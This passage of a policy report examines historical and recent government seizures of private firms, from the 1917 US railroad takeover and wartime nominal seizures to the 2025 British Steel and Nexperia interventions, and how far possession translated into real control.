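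McAdoo also relieved the company presidents of responsibility for operations, quoting the saying that "no man can serve two masters." A president had a duty to his shareholders, who might object if he gave business to a rival. The federal managers who took over usually came from the same railroad's operating staff. Many were the presidents themselves, but in other cases McAdoo chose a subordinate whose loyalty he trusted more. All of them had to give up their company positions and work for the government. The seizure was then no longer nominal, unlike some later ones in which the owners' managers stayed in charge.

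On 29 June 1918 the government released from its control 2,161 short lines, factory railroads and other small operations that it did not need for the war. Wilson had meanwhile decided to put the country's telegraph and telephone systems under the Postmaster General.

### What the government changed

The most useful change was a permit system. Before the war, a railroad accepted whatever freight a customer brought without first checking whether the terminal had room. Under the new system, it could not accept freight covered by the rules until an official issued a permit, which depended on whether the recipient could unload the cars without delay. Freight for export stayed where it was until a ship was likely to be available. Dixon credits this system alone with making it possible to carry the huge wartime traffic without congestion.

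Officials also sent freight by the shortest route, whichever company owned the track. This worked less well in the East, where so many trains took the direct lines that officials had to send some back to longer ones. At each main rail center, one manager took charge of all the freight terminals. In parts of Chicago, as many as 19 railroads had been serving the same plant or district. In New York, the Pennsylvania Railroad's passenger station opened to two competing railroads.

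Under federal control, freight cars went wherever they were needed. Normally about half of them were on their owners' tracks at any time, but after a year the share was little more than a quarter. This helped in the emergency but caused trouble later. Eastern railroads' coal cars ended up in the West and western railroads' grain cars in the East, far from the shops whose workers knew how to maintain them.

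The government ordered 1,930 locomotives and 100,000 freight cars to standard designs and assigned them to particular railroads. Many companies protested that the cars did not suit their traffic and that they would have to pay wartime prices for them. McAdoo also cut passenger service by about 67 million train-miles a year, a little over 10%. He hoped people would travel less, but passenger traffic was 8% higher in 1918 than in 1917.

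Railroad workers received large raises in 1918, backdated to January. The first award raised pay by 43% for workers who had earned $50 a month at the end of 1915, tapering to almost nothing for those who had earned $250. McAdoo made eight hours the basic working day and ordered equal pay for women and Black employees who did work similar to white men's. Together with later awards, the raises added an estimated $965 million a year to operating costs.

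To help cover these costs, McAdoo set a minimum passenger fare of 3 cents a mile on 10 June and raised freight rates by 25% on 25 June. When the companies asked for a 15% increase in freight rates in April 1917, they had to justify it to the regulator. Under the Federal Control Act, the regulator could review McAdoo's rates only after they took effect.

### What the owners received

According to Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, the government rented the railroads and "did not take title" to them. Each company's rent, which officials called the standard return, was its average annual operating income for the three years ending 30 June 1917. Operating income meant revenue minus operating expenses and taxes, adjusted for the rents that railroads paid each other for equipment and shared facilities. The Interstate Commerce Commission certified the figure.

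Suppose a railroad had operating income of $8 million in the first year, $12 million in the second and $10 million in the third. Its standard return would be:

($8 million + $12 million + $10 million) ÷ 3 = $10 million a year

The company received that amount however the line performed under federal control.

| Operating income under federal control | Company receives | Result for the government |
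|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $10 million | Loses $3 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $12 million | $10 million | Keeps $2 million |

If a railroad company paid for a $2 million freight yard that the government had approved, the government would add a reasonable return on that money to the rent it paid the company. At 6%, for example, the rent would rise by $120,000 a year. But the company had to pay the special wartime taxes itself, and it could not raise its dividend without permission. The government promised to return the property in substantially the same state of repair.

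A company that rejected the agreement could receive up to 90% of its estimated rent, or $9 million in this example, while it argued for more, first before a board of three referees and then, if necessary, in the Court of Claims. The Southern Railway was one of 57 large railroad and terminal companies that never signed. It had recently paid for improvements that had not yet raised its income during the three test years, so the formula gave it too little.

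The rent for the whole system was about $945 million a year, and many people thought the companies had done extraordinarily well. The test period included a record year, 1916, but also a poor one, 1915, and Dixon considers the bargain fair to both sides. The government issued the final contract only in late October 1918, ten months after it took over the railroads and about two weeks before the war ended. An official can evidently take over first and settle the details later, provided the owners trust the basic formula.

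### The cost to the Treasury

The railroads did not earn enough to cover the rent the government owed their owners. In April 1920 Walker Hines, who had succeeded McAdoo as Director General, put the government's loss over 26 months at about $900 million, or $35 million a month. In 1921 James Davis, a later Director General, raised the estimate to more than $1.2 billion after adding items such as compensation for short lines and damage from a forest fire in Minnesota.

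Congress also guaranteed the companies' income for six months after it returned the lines, which cost another $668 million for the large railroads alone. Adding Davis's estimate brings the total to nearly $1.9 billion, although Davis had not yet settled all the claims. The government had also lent the companies money for equipment and improvements. Dixon expected these loans to reach about $940 million, but the companies had to repay them, so they were not losses.

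Much of the deficit came from decisions about prices. Workers' first raises applied from January 1918, but freight rates did not rise until late June. Hines calculated that if rates had also gone up in January, the railroads would have covered their rent until October 1919. He chose not to raise rates again in 1919, partly because he feared businesses would use the increase as an excuse to raise their own prices. By 1919 wholesale prices were 112% higher than in 1913, while the average freight charge had risen only 35%. Taxpayers were paying part of the shippers' bills, so the deficit is weak evidence that the government ran the railroads badly.

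### How well federal control worked

McAdoo reported in September 1918 that the excess of loaded cars in the East was gone. He was assessing his own work, and warmer weather must have helped, but the railroads had cleared the backlog while carrying more freight than in 1917.

Under government control, freight cars carried heavier loads but moved more slowly. The average load was 27.0 tons in 1917, 29.1 in 1918 and 27.8 in 1919, while the average distance a car covered each day was 26.1 miles in 1917, 24.9 in 1918 and 23.1 in 1919. Dixon attributes the heavier loads to a campaign that the War Board had begun before the takeover, so the companies deserve some of the credit for them.

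Railroad employment rose from about 1.65 million in 1916 to 1.89 million in 1919, as the eight-hour day meant that the railroads needed more people to do the same work. Critics claimed that the government had hired several hundred thousand unnecessary workers, but employees worked slightly fewer total hours in 1919 than in 1916. Freight traffic was about the same in both years, and passenger traffic was a third higher in 1919.

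Dixon judges the first year a necessity and "on the whole a success," and the second an unsatisfactory period of waiting. Martorelli calls the whole experiment "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial," and notes that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War. The case for unified control is strongest for permits, shared terminals and pooled cars, because competing companies had failed to arrange these. It is harder to show that the government had to take possession of the railroads to get these results, because Congress never tried suspending the antitrust laws and leaving the War Board in charge.

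### The return of the lines

After the armistice of November 1918, passengers wanted their old train service back and shippers wanted to choose their own routes again. The railroad unions, which had gained a great deal from federal control, supported permanent nationalization. Congress instead passed the Transportation Act of 1920 (the Esch–Cummins Act). Wilson signed it on 28 February, and the companies regained control of their lines on 1 March.

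The Act provided the six-month income guarantee, prevented rate cuts before September, and let the companies repay much of what they owed the government over ten years at 6% interest. It also created a Railroad Labor Board to handle pay disputes. During equipment shortages or traffic congestion, the Interstate Commerce Commission could now direct how railroads used their cars, regardless of who owned them. Future governments could therefore order, without seizing the railroads, some of the pooling that had been so difficult in 1917.

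The government and the railroad companies kept arguing about the condition of the property. Nobody had surveyed the tracks or counted the supplies when the government took over, so neither side could prove what it had received or returned. Davis expected the companies to claim $700 million to $800 million for poor maintenance. By July 1921 he had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million. An official who takes over a facility should record its condition on the first day, even in an emergency.

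### Why possession became control

Wilson's proclamation gave the government the right to possess the railroads, but the government gained effective control because the people who ran them stayed and followed its orders. They knew which locomotives could climb a particular grade, how much weight a bridge could bear, and how many cars a yard could hold. McAdoo could replace a company president because the railroad had other senior people who understood its operations, whereas a phone network with 20 engineers might have nobody to promote.

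The staff also already knew how to do the work the government was asking for. A dispatcher who could send a train over one company's track needed no new skills to send it over another's. The main obstacle had been that a company lost revenue when its traffic went elsewhere, and the standard return removed that obstacle. In the earlier example, the first company would receive the same rent whether it kept the 100 carloads or gave them to its rival, so its managers no longer had a commercial reason to resist.

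McAdoo also gave workers reasons to cooperate. Besides raising their pay, he barred discrimination against union members and put the head of the firemen's union in charge of his labor division. He set up four boards, with equal numbers from management and the unions, to settle disputes over existing agreements. The boards reached agreement in nearly all of the thousands of cases they heard.

This cooperation weakened while the government's legal powers were still in force. After the armistice, many of the executives who had joined the Railroad Administration went back to private railroad companies, and less able men replaced them. Joint terminals began to break up, and officials abandoned several of the wartime routing rules. In the summer of 1919, with prices still rising, some workers went on strike without their unions' approval. Hines had all of McAdoo's authority, but his managers and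 workers expected to have a different employer within months.

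## Seizures that left the owners' managers in charge

Unlike the railroad takeover of 1917, many later American seizures remained nominal throughout, with the owners' managers still running the business. Presidents used nominal seizures mainly against strikes. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during the Second World War alone, usually of companies that made war materials.

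A seizure that leaves the owners' managers in charge can succeed by one standard and fail by another. In *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967), Blackman distinguishes four standards: keeping production going, enforcing the president's decisions on labor, settling the dispute, and limiting interference with managers.

### The coal mines in 1943 and 1946

On 1 May 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of coal mines where miners had gone on strike or threatened to. The same day, the Secretary signed an order covering most of the country's mines. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), mine officials had to agree to run the mines as agents of the government. Every mine had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!", and the government appealed to the miners to dig coal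 as a public duty.

The same officials still gave the daily orders. The main change was a pay raise to comply with a decision of the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labor disputes. The appeal to duty had limited effect, and miners walked out again in June while the flags were still flying.

The government seized the mines again in 1946, under orders much like those of 1943. That November the miners' union prepared to strike against the government. A federal judge ordered the union to withdraw the notice that would start the strike. When the union ignored the order, he fined it and its president, John L. Lewis, for contempt of court. Lewis sent the miners back to work within days.

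The judge could intervene because the government had taken possession of the mines. A 1932 law barred federal courts from stopping most strikes against private employers, but the Supreme Court held in 1947 that it did not protect a union whose members now worked for the government. The union had argued that the government's role in the mines was "for the most part fictional and for the remainder nominal only." The Court disagreed and treated the mines as if the government owned them outright. It upheld the contempt judgments but reduced the union's fine.

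A nominal seizure could therefore have real force. The government wanted to stop the union from calling the miners out, and possession of the mines enabled it to get a court order backed by fines. This did not require officials who knew how to run a mine.

### The telephone and telegraph companies, 1918–1919

The government had tried a nominal seizure on a larger scale during the First World War. At midnight on 31 July 1918, Postmaster General Albert Burleson took possession of the country's telephone and telegraph systems. In an order of 1 August, he told employees to continue in their jobs and report to the same officers.

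Janson and Yoo (2013) point out in *The Wires Go to War* that the Post Office had neither the experience nor the staff to run a large phone network. Burleson first supervised the companies through a committee of himself, two postal officials and a member of the Tariff Commission. A board of four industry executives replaced the committee on 1 January 1919. Its chairman, Union Bethell, was first vice president of AT&T, which controlled the Bell System, the largest group of telephone companies. He gave the board's legal, engineering and accounting posts to the AT&T officers who held the same posts at the company, and AT&T paid their salaries. For the more than 8,000 independent telephone companies, the board relied on the vice president of their trade association.

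According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), Bell's officers kept "de facto control" of the system, with very little interference from Washington. The government took on the financial risk under a contract of October 1918, which covered the Bell companies' expenses and taxes and guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share.

As costs rose, Burleson had to choose between a growing deficit and higher charges. On the companies' advice, he raised long-distance rates in December 1918 and local rates the following March. Before the takeover, the Bell companies had been seeking such increases from one state after another. When several states challenged the new rates, AT&T lent the Post Office its general solicitor to help defend them, and the Supreme Court upheld the rates on 2 June 1919.

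AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, was already campaigning for the return of the network. Congress returned it on 1 August and let Burleson's rates continue for four months unless local authorities changed them. The government had lost more than $9 million. The Federal Communications Commission attributed the loss to the contract and how Burleson had organized control, not to inefficient operation, since the same people had run the system before, during and after the takeover.

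It is hard to say whether the takeover served its military purpose of keeping messages moving and secret. The Secretary of War had told Congress in July 1918 that the takeover was not a military necessity "at this minute," though it might become one, and the fighting ended that November. Burleson also wanted a single national system. He approved 34 mergers of competing telephone companies but did not achieve his larger hope of permanent government control of the wires.

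Burleson did remove one group of managers. The Commercial Cable Company refused to let him run its undersea cables together with those of its rival, Western Union. In December 1918 he put Western Union's president in charge of the company's cables. Janson and Yoo report that when the company kept resisting, he barred its officers, directors and owners from any supervision and appointed a member of the operating board to run it. Burleson could do this because Western Union already knew how to operate Atlantic cables. A government facing an uncooperative AI company would need a rival that could run the same system.

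### The railroads, 1950–1952

The Army's seizure of the railroads during the Korean War involved even less supervision. President Truman seized the Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad on 8 July 1950, during a strike by its switchmen. He seized 196 more railroads on 25 August, three days before a nationwide strike was due to start. His orders cited the 1916 act that Wilson had used.

Within days, the Army signed an operating agreement with each company. The agreements left title with the owners and limited the government to the rights it needed to prevent a labor dispute from interrupting service.

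Much of what is known about the arrangement comes from *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, which O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues filed in May 1952 as lawyers for three rail unions that wanted to end the seizure. They reported that the Army flew no flags over the railroads, took no inventory, stationed nobody there and, unlike Truman's officials at the steel mills, appointed no operating managers. The railroads kept hiring, dismissing and assigning their own workers. They also signed more than a hundred contracts with the unions, and the government was not a party to any of them.

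The Army tried to change wages once, in February 1951, when it directed the railroads to pay train workers an extra 5 cents an hour and yard workers an extra 12½ cents. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this was less than half what the companies had already offered. When some companies declined to pay the increase, the Army suggested more bargaining.

The seizure mostly kept the trains running, with help from the courts. On 9 March 1952 the unions struck on part of the New York Central and at the St. Louis terminals, and two days later a judge ordered them back to work. But the dispute lasted until a settlement in May 1952, about 21 months after the main seizure, and the Army then gave up possession.

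The unions blamed the seizure itself for the delay. Since the seizure began, the railroads had earned $1.66 billion after taxes, while about 150,000 of their workers could not strike and were still on 1948 wages, apart from the small increase. During the March strike, a New York Central vice president offered to fly to Cleveland to discuss better terms, but he canceled the meeting once the judge had stopped the strike. The unions' lawyers had reason to stress this episode, and the railroads might have explained it differently. Still, a company would understandably be slow to compromise while the government was preventing strikes and letting it keep the profits.

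Nominal seizures often ran smoothly, partly because the phone companies and the railroads kept their managers, their property and a good income, and the government mostly asked them to do what they already wanted to do. An official who only needs service to continue can accept that arrangement, but the owner will probably gain from it and may prolong the dispute.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order and retail business with about 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. He refused to obey the government's War Labor Board or renew a contract with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse. The union went on strike on 12 April 1944.

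On 25 April, Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the company's Chicago facilities. The under secretary arrived the next morning, and a U.S. marshal, eight deputies and nearly four dozen soldiers joined him. Avery would not cooperate, and when he refused to leave his chair on 27 April, two soldiers carried him out of the building.

The soldiers had physical access to the headquarters, but Avery kept managing most of the company's affairs by telephone. The Commerce Department only "nominally ran the company," according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018). The department returned the company on 9 May, after the union held an election and the employees went back to work. By then the government had ended the strike, but it had not changed Avery's mind. If an owner can control a company's software remotely, removing him from the building will achieve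 even less unless officials also cut off his system access.

Another strike broke out at Montgomery Ward's Detroit stores that December. This time Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to take over properties in nine cities. In his *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt argued that the company could not set aside wartime policy just because Avery disapproved of how the government handled labor disputes.

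The Army held these properties until 18 October 1945. It ran them with 75 officers, 50 enlisted personnel and 15 civilians, according to Time's *Experiment Querulous*. It raised pay and enforced the Board's order, which required union members to stay in the union and the company to deduct dues from their wages. The Army also seems to have run the stores competently, since the company was pleased with the stocks built up for Christmas.

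But the Army controlled only 10 of the company's 640 stores, and these never earned enough to cover the $800,000 in back pay the Board had also ordered. The Army also could not control what Avery did after it left. He promptly canceled the union rules, and the union prepared to strike again. A War Department official told Time that the department had accomplished nothing.

That verdict is a little harsh, since the workers kept their raises and the Army had enforced the Board's order for most of a year. But the official was right about the longer term, because an order that management opposes may last only as long as the government is there to enforce it.

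The legal basis was also uncertain. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize plants equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of useful materials, and a district judge ruled that the act did not cover Montgomery Ward. An appeals court reversed him, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the company before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Court ordered the case dismissed as moot.

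### Who pays for a temporary taking

The government has to pay for a nominal seizure, even one that changes very little. It held a mine owned by Pewee Coal, a small company, from 1 May to 12 October 1943. The company lost $36,128.96 in that period and sued for all of it. A lower court awarded only $2,241.26, the part it attributed to government operation, mainly the higher wages the War Labor Board had required. The government appealed, arguing that it owed nothing.

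The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951. Justice Black reasoned that the government had taken Pewee's property and entered the mining business, so it was entitled to the profits and had to bear the losses, even if Pewee might have lost more without the seizure. A government that seizes a mine to gain authority over its workers therefore cannot dismiss the seizure as a formality when the owner seeks compensation.

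The ruling has limits. Black wrote for only four of the nine justices, so his broad principle carries less weight than the result. Pewee had not appealed the smaller award, so the Court did not decide who should bear the other $33,887.70. Pewee also never asked for rent, although the usual compensation for temporarily taking a business is the reasonable value of its use.

Suppose the government holds a cement plant for three months, during which the plant loses $200,000, and a fair rent would be $500,000 a month. On Black's reasoning, the government would owe $1.5 million in rent and absorb the loss, for a total of $1.7 million. If the plant instead made a profit of $200,000, the government could keep it, and the seizure would cost $1.3 million.

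The government and the owners can agree on other terms. In 1950 the railroads operated for their own account, so they kept their profits. The telephone contract left the government with the deficit.

Without an agreement, the parties may argue over the bill after the government leaves. The Army calculated that it had spent $1.2 million more than it had collected while running 10 Montgomery Ward stores. The company paid $719,320 and withheld the rest as damages for lost goodwill, extra record-keeping and higher wages. It also refused to cover the $450,000 that the Army had spent on the occupation, mostly on pay and living costs for its staff. That left the Army about $930,000 short.

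## British Steel and Nexperia, two interventions of 2025

In 2025, the British and Dutch governments each overrode the Chinese owner of an industrial company. British ministers took control of British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in northern England, on 12 April. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister gave himself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The British government kept the Scunthorpe furnaces running. The Dutch government could protect Nexperia's operations in Europe but could not control its factory in China, and carmakers soon ran short of chips.

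### The threat to the blast furnaces

Scunthorpe has the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. A blast furnace has to stay hot, and restarting one that has cooled is difficult and expensive. An owner can therefore come close to closing one for good by not buying more ore.

Jingye, a Chinese steel group, bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes more than two years of talks about replacing the furnaces with electric ones that melt scrap. In September 2023 the company asked for £744 million in public support. The government made a final offer of £500 million on 24 March 2025, and Jingye refused it the next day, citing losses of £700,000 a day. On 27 March, British Steel began consulting its workers about closing the furnaces.

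On 28 March officials told ministers there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and recommended helping the local area instead of trying to stop the closure. Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials had been canceled and that cargoes had been diverted or not paid for. The works had only days left before stocks reached their minimum level. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but by 10 April it still had no agreement with Jingye.

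### An act passed in one day

Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed emergency legislation the same day. The business department's senior official had no time to assess whether the plan was feasible or good value, so the business secretary formally instructed the department to go ahead without the usual spending checks.

Section 2 of the UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister intervene when a steel company has stopped using equipment in England, or may stop, and the minister considers its continued use to be in the public interest. After giving the company notice, the minister can issue written directions to the company and its managers. A direction can require them to run the equipment in a certain way, sign contracts, hire staff, appoint officers, make payments or hand over information. The government's *Commentary on provisions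 of Act* adds that a direction can make the company cancel or change contracts of sale, supply or carriage, which ministers would need to do if the company had already sold the ore for its furnaces.

Under section 3, the minister can act in the company's place if it disobeys a direction, or if there is a risk that it will. He can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use, and the law treats his acts as the company's own. He can also enter the premises, by force if necessary, and require anyone on the site to help. For example, if the minister directed British Steel to order 50,000 tonnes of ore and the directors seemed likely to delay until the furnaces went cold, he could sign the contract himself, which would bind British Steel.

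Anyone who disobeys a direction, or refuses to help, without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. A parent company also commits an offense if it deliberately hinders compliance. The minister can ask the High Court for an injunction and can recover his expenses from the steel company or others in its group. People who obey him cannot be sued for doing so. He may set up a scheme to compensate the company but does not have to.

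The minister can use these powers only for the "continued and safe use" of the equipment, so they would not help to close a steelworks. Within that purpose they are very broad. Unlike regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, directions to a steel company have no time limit and need no vote in Parliament. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* calls them "disguised legislation" for this reason. The criticism is partly fair, because the Act covers every steelmaker in England and has no end date. But the government issued 17 instructions in the first nine and a half months, some on matters as routine as accepting a payment, and a vote on each would have achieved little. A minister promised instead to update Parliament every four working weeks and to repeal the Act as soon as possible.

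### Securing ore, staff and cash

Officials were at Scunthorpe on the evening of 12 April, with advisers from the accounting firm EY. The secretary of state had instructed British Steel to maintain the furnaces, report daily and admit his officials. The government also barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Blocking access to the accounts may have mattered more, because someone off site could still have cancelled an order or withheld a payment. Jingye took no further part in running British Steel, unlike Sewell Avery, who had kept managing Montgomery Ward by telephone.

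The department spent £17.4 million on raw materials from two suppliers, Javelin and LKAB, and gave the materials to the company. The first shipment after the takeover reached the port of Immingham on 15 April. A week later British Steel announced that it had secured the future operation of both furnaces, but on 25 April the works was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. The ship carrying more arrived on 30 April. Stocks then recovered, and by the end of January 2026 managers had rated all of them "green" for 27 weeks in a row.

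Staffing was easier because British Steel had 3,683 permanent employees on the day of the takeover who already knew how to run the furnaces. Two days later, the company appointed an interim chief executive and a chief commercial officer. It also had to recruit for 203 critical roles, including a chief operating officer. By 31 January 2026, it had 4,052 permanent employees, including some who had left and come back. EY's advisers also knew the company, because EY had managed it during the insolvency before Jingye bought it.

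The cash arrangements reflected Jingye's continued ownership of British Steel. The company forecast its cash needs with EY's help and asked the department for money. The Treasury approved each payment separately, and the department took about three working days to make it. The department then wrote to tell Jingye and formally instructed British Steel to accept the money, presumably to stop anyone from claiming later that the company had taken on the debt without authority.

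The works still ran poorly. According to the National Audit Office, steel production was below plan almost every week up to the end of January 2026, partly because the equipment was old and had been poorly maintained. In May 2025 an eruption of molten steel injured an employee, and in December unplanned outages affected both furnaces. The government approved only about £1 million of investment because it did not want to pay for equipment that a later rebuilding might make useless.

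### The cost and the change of ownership

The department gave British Steel £359 million between 12 April 2025 and 31 January 2026. The company spent £209 million of it on raw materials, £57 million on staff, £32 million on energy and most of the rest on other running costs. By 18 June 2026 the total was £555 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). In September the company was still costing taxpayers £1.3 million a day, and at that rate the bill would have reached about £770 million by the start of December. British Steel legally owes the money, but nobody has set a repayment date, and the National Audit Office doubts that the company can repay it.

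Whether this was worth it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In January 2025, government analysts estimated that, in a reasonable worst case, closure could eliminate up to 10,000 jobs and reduce local output by £802 million over five years. They thought £253 million of public money could cut the lost output to about £302 million. By June 2026, ministers had spent more than twice that £253 million on keeping the works open.

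That comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the cheaper option would have ended steelmaking from ore in Britain. The department also expected closure to cost Network Rail, which runs most of the country's railways, £300 million over two years. But in 2023 officials had told ministers that the national security arguments for keeping the furnaces "are not substantiated." Ministers were also slow to decide what to do with the time the intervention gave them, and in September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee found that the government still had no credible plan to make the company financially sustainable.

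Jingye kept legal title to British Steel for 15 months after it lost control. Talks on a long-term rescue failed, and the government introduced a nationalization bill in May 2026. The bill became law on 15 July, and the state took ownership the next day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. The Chinese government accused Britain of taking over the company "forcibly," and Jingye demanded full compensation for its losses. NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026) reported that an independent assessor will decide what Jingye receives, and that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said there was a "possibility" it would receive nothing.

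The transfer of ownership gave ministers no new control over the furnaces. It mattered more for the company's future, because rebuilding the works under the 2025 Act would have meant investing public money in Jingye's property. Since nationalization, British Steel has bought the assets of Liberty Merchant Bar, an idle steel mill in Scunthorpe. SteelOrbis' *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe* reports that the purchase removes a possible obstacle to redeveloping the site.

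### The Dutch order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became its chief executive.

The Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets the Dutch government act to prevent goods from becoming unavailable in an emergency. It targets production by individual companies, not whole industries. No minister had used it since 1952 until Vincent Karremans, the minister of economic affairs, invoked it against Nexperia on 30 September 2025.

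The Dutch government (2025) said that it had seen signs of "serious governance shortcomings" that threatened important technology and production in Europe. It later alleged that the chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology, knowledge and product assets to a foreign entity.

The order let Karremans block or reverse a company decision that could harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply of its products. For example, the minister could have blocked or reversed a decision by the chief executive to move a production line from Germany to China. Ordinary production could continue, and the order did not put officials in charge of it. The order was closer to a direction than a seizure, although news reports often called it a seizure. It mostly let Karremans tell Nexperia what not to do, whereas British ministers could sign British Steel's contracts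 and appoint its officers.

### The Amsterdam court's separate measures

Individual members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to open an inquiry. In October 2025 the court, rather than the minister, suspended Zhang. It also appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government said that it had not made these decisions and was not responsible for them.

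The court's measures gave it more control than the order gave Karremans. To use his veto, he had to learn of each harmful decision in time to stop it. The court replaced the person making the decisions and took away the votes Wingtech could have used to reinstate him. The court's measures also remained in force long after Karremans suspended his order.

### China's export ban and the divided company

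China responded in October with an export control covering all of Nexperia's sites in the country. The company's plant in Dongguan packages its chips, which means enclosing each one and adding the contacts that connect it to a circuit board. The control stopped finished chips from reaching customers abroad. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other sources of chips, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

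The Chinese unit then accused headquarters of disrupting its production by interrupting shipments of wafers, the silicon discs that a factory cuts into chips. Headquarters replied that the Chinese unit had ignored its instructions. Nexperia's Dutch company owned 100% of its main Chinese subsidiary, so it formally had the right to give those instructions. Withholding wafers was one of the few ways it could put pressure on the Chinese unit, but this also reduced the supply of chips to Nexperia's customers.

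Diplomacy restored the chip supply. After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late October, Beijing agreed to let exports resume. Karremans said on 6 November that he trusted the chips would reach customers in the coming days. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing his order, he suspended it and described the step as a response to Chinese goodwill. The court's measures remained in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

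### Conflicting court orders in 2026

On 11 February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. The judges found that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. They also saw signs that Zhang had changed its strategy in anticipation of sanctions without consulting colleagues, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal.

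Wingtech took the dispute to a court in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported on 1 September that the court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker, along with Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In early November the court also barred six parties from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain patents and other assets.

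Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands on 3 November. According to Wingtech, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion and accuses them of building a separate, competing supply chain in China. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, withdraw the claims it had filed in China in May, and not enforce that month's Chinese order. Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

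Wingtech plans to appeal. It argues that the Dutch ruling exceeds the court's jurisdiction and cannot be enforced in China, and it has warned that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports the company's arguments sympathetically, but the point about enforcement in China is hard to dispute.

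If managers in Nijmegen told an executive in Dongguan to transfer a patent covered by the Chinese order, he might face a penalty from a local court for obeying. If he refused, the most the managers could do quickly would be to dismiss him, and a Chinese court might not uphold the dismissal. Most people in his position would obey the local court. A Dutch court would probably also struggle to collect €300 million in penalties from Wingtech's property inside China, though it has more influence over Wingtech's investment in Nexperia.

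By November 2026 the chip shortage had eased, but Nexperia "remains fractured along national lines," according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The court-appointed managers have proposed making the split permanent. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest of the company, where outside investors would take majority control. Wingtech rejected the plan, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

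### The dispute over the Dutch order

The Dutch government defends the order as an exceptional measure against one company's management, and says nothing else would have protected European interests well enough. It denies acting against any particular country. It also points out that the court independently found good reason to doubt how Zhang was running the company. This finding is the government's best evidence, especially since the court held to it in February after hearing Wingtech's lawyers. But the judges were considering whether Nexperia was well run, not whether the minister needed a 1952 law to deal with it, and in February they had not yet decided whether there had been mismanagement.

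Beijing claims that the Netherlands invoked the Act unlawfully. Wingtech's lawyers told the court that the order had surprised the company and that Zhang was a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble. Wingtech accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors and calls their conduct an "expropriation." The government's allegations concern what one executive did, which is a reasonable answer to the charge of discrimination. But one of the order's tests was whether a decision threatened Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European company, so a Chinese owner could fairly object that nationality was part of the case against it.

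The order is easier to defend as a way to keep technology in Europe than as a way to keep chips available. Beijing caused the shortage that began within weeks, but Dutch officials knew where Nexperia packaged its chips and could have foreseen retaliation. The shortage was temporary, however, and Europe might have found it much harder to recover technology that had already left. The court's measures might have been enough alone, but Karremans could not have been sure on 30 September that the judges would grant them.

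### Why control stopped at the border

| | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees stayed and followed the new managers | European managers accepted the court's measures, but the Chinese unit resisted headquarters |
| Sites | Both furnaces on one site in England | Headquarters in Nijmegen, packaging in Dongguan |
| Inputs | Ore and coal from suppliers willing to sell | The Chinese plant needed wafers from headquarters, which needed the plant to package them |
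| Jurisdiction | The works and its staff were under English law | Dutch and Chinese courts issued conflicting orders |

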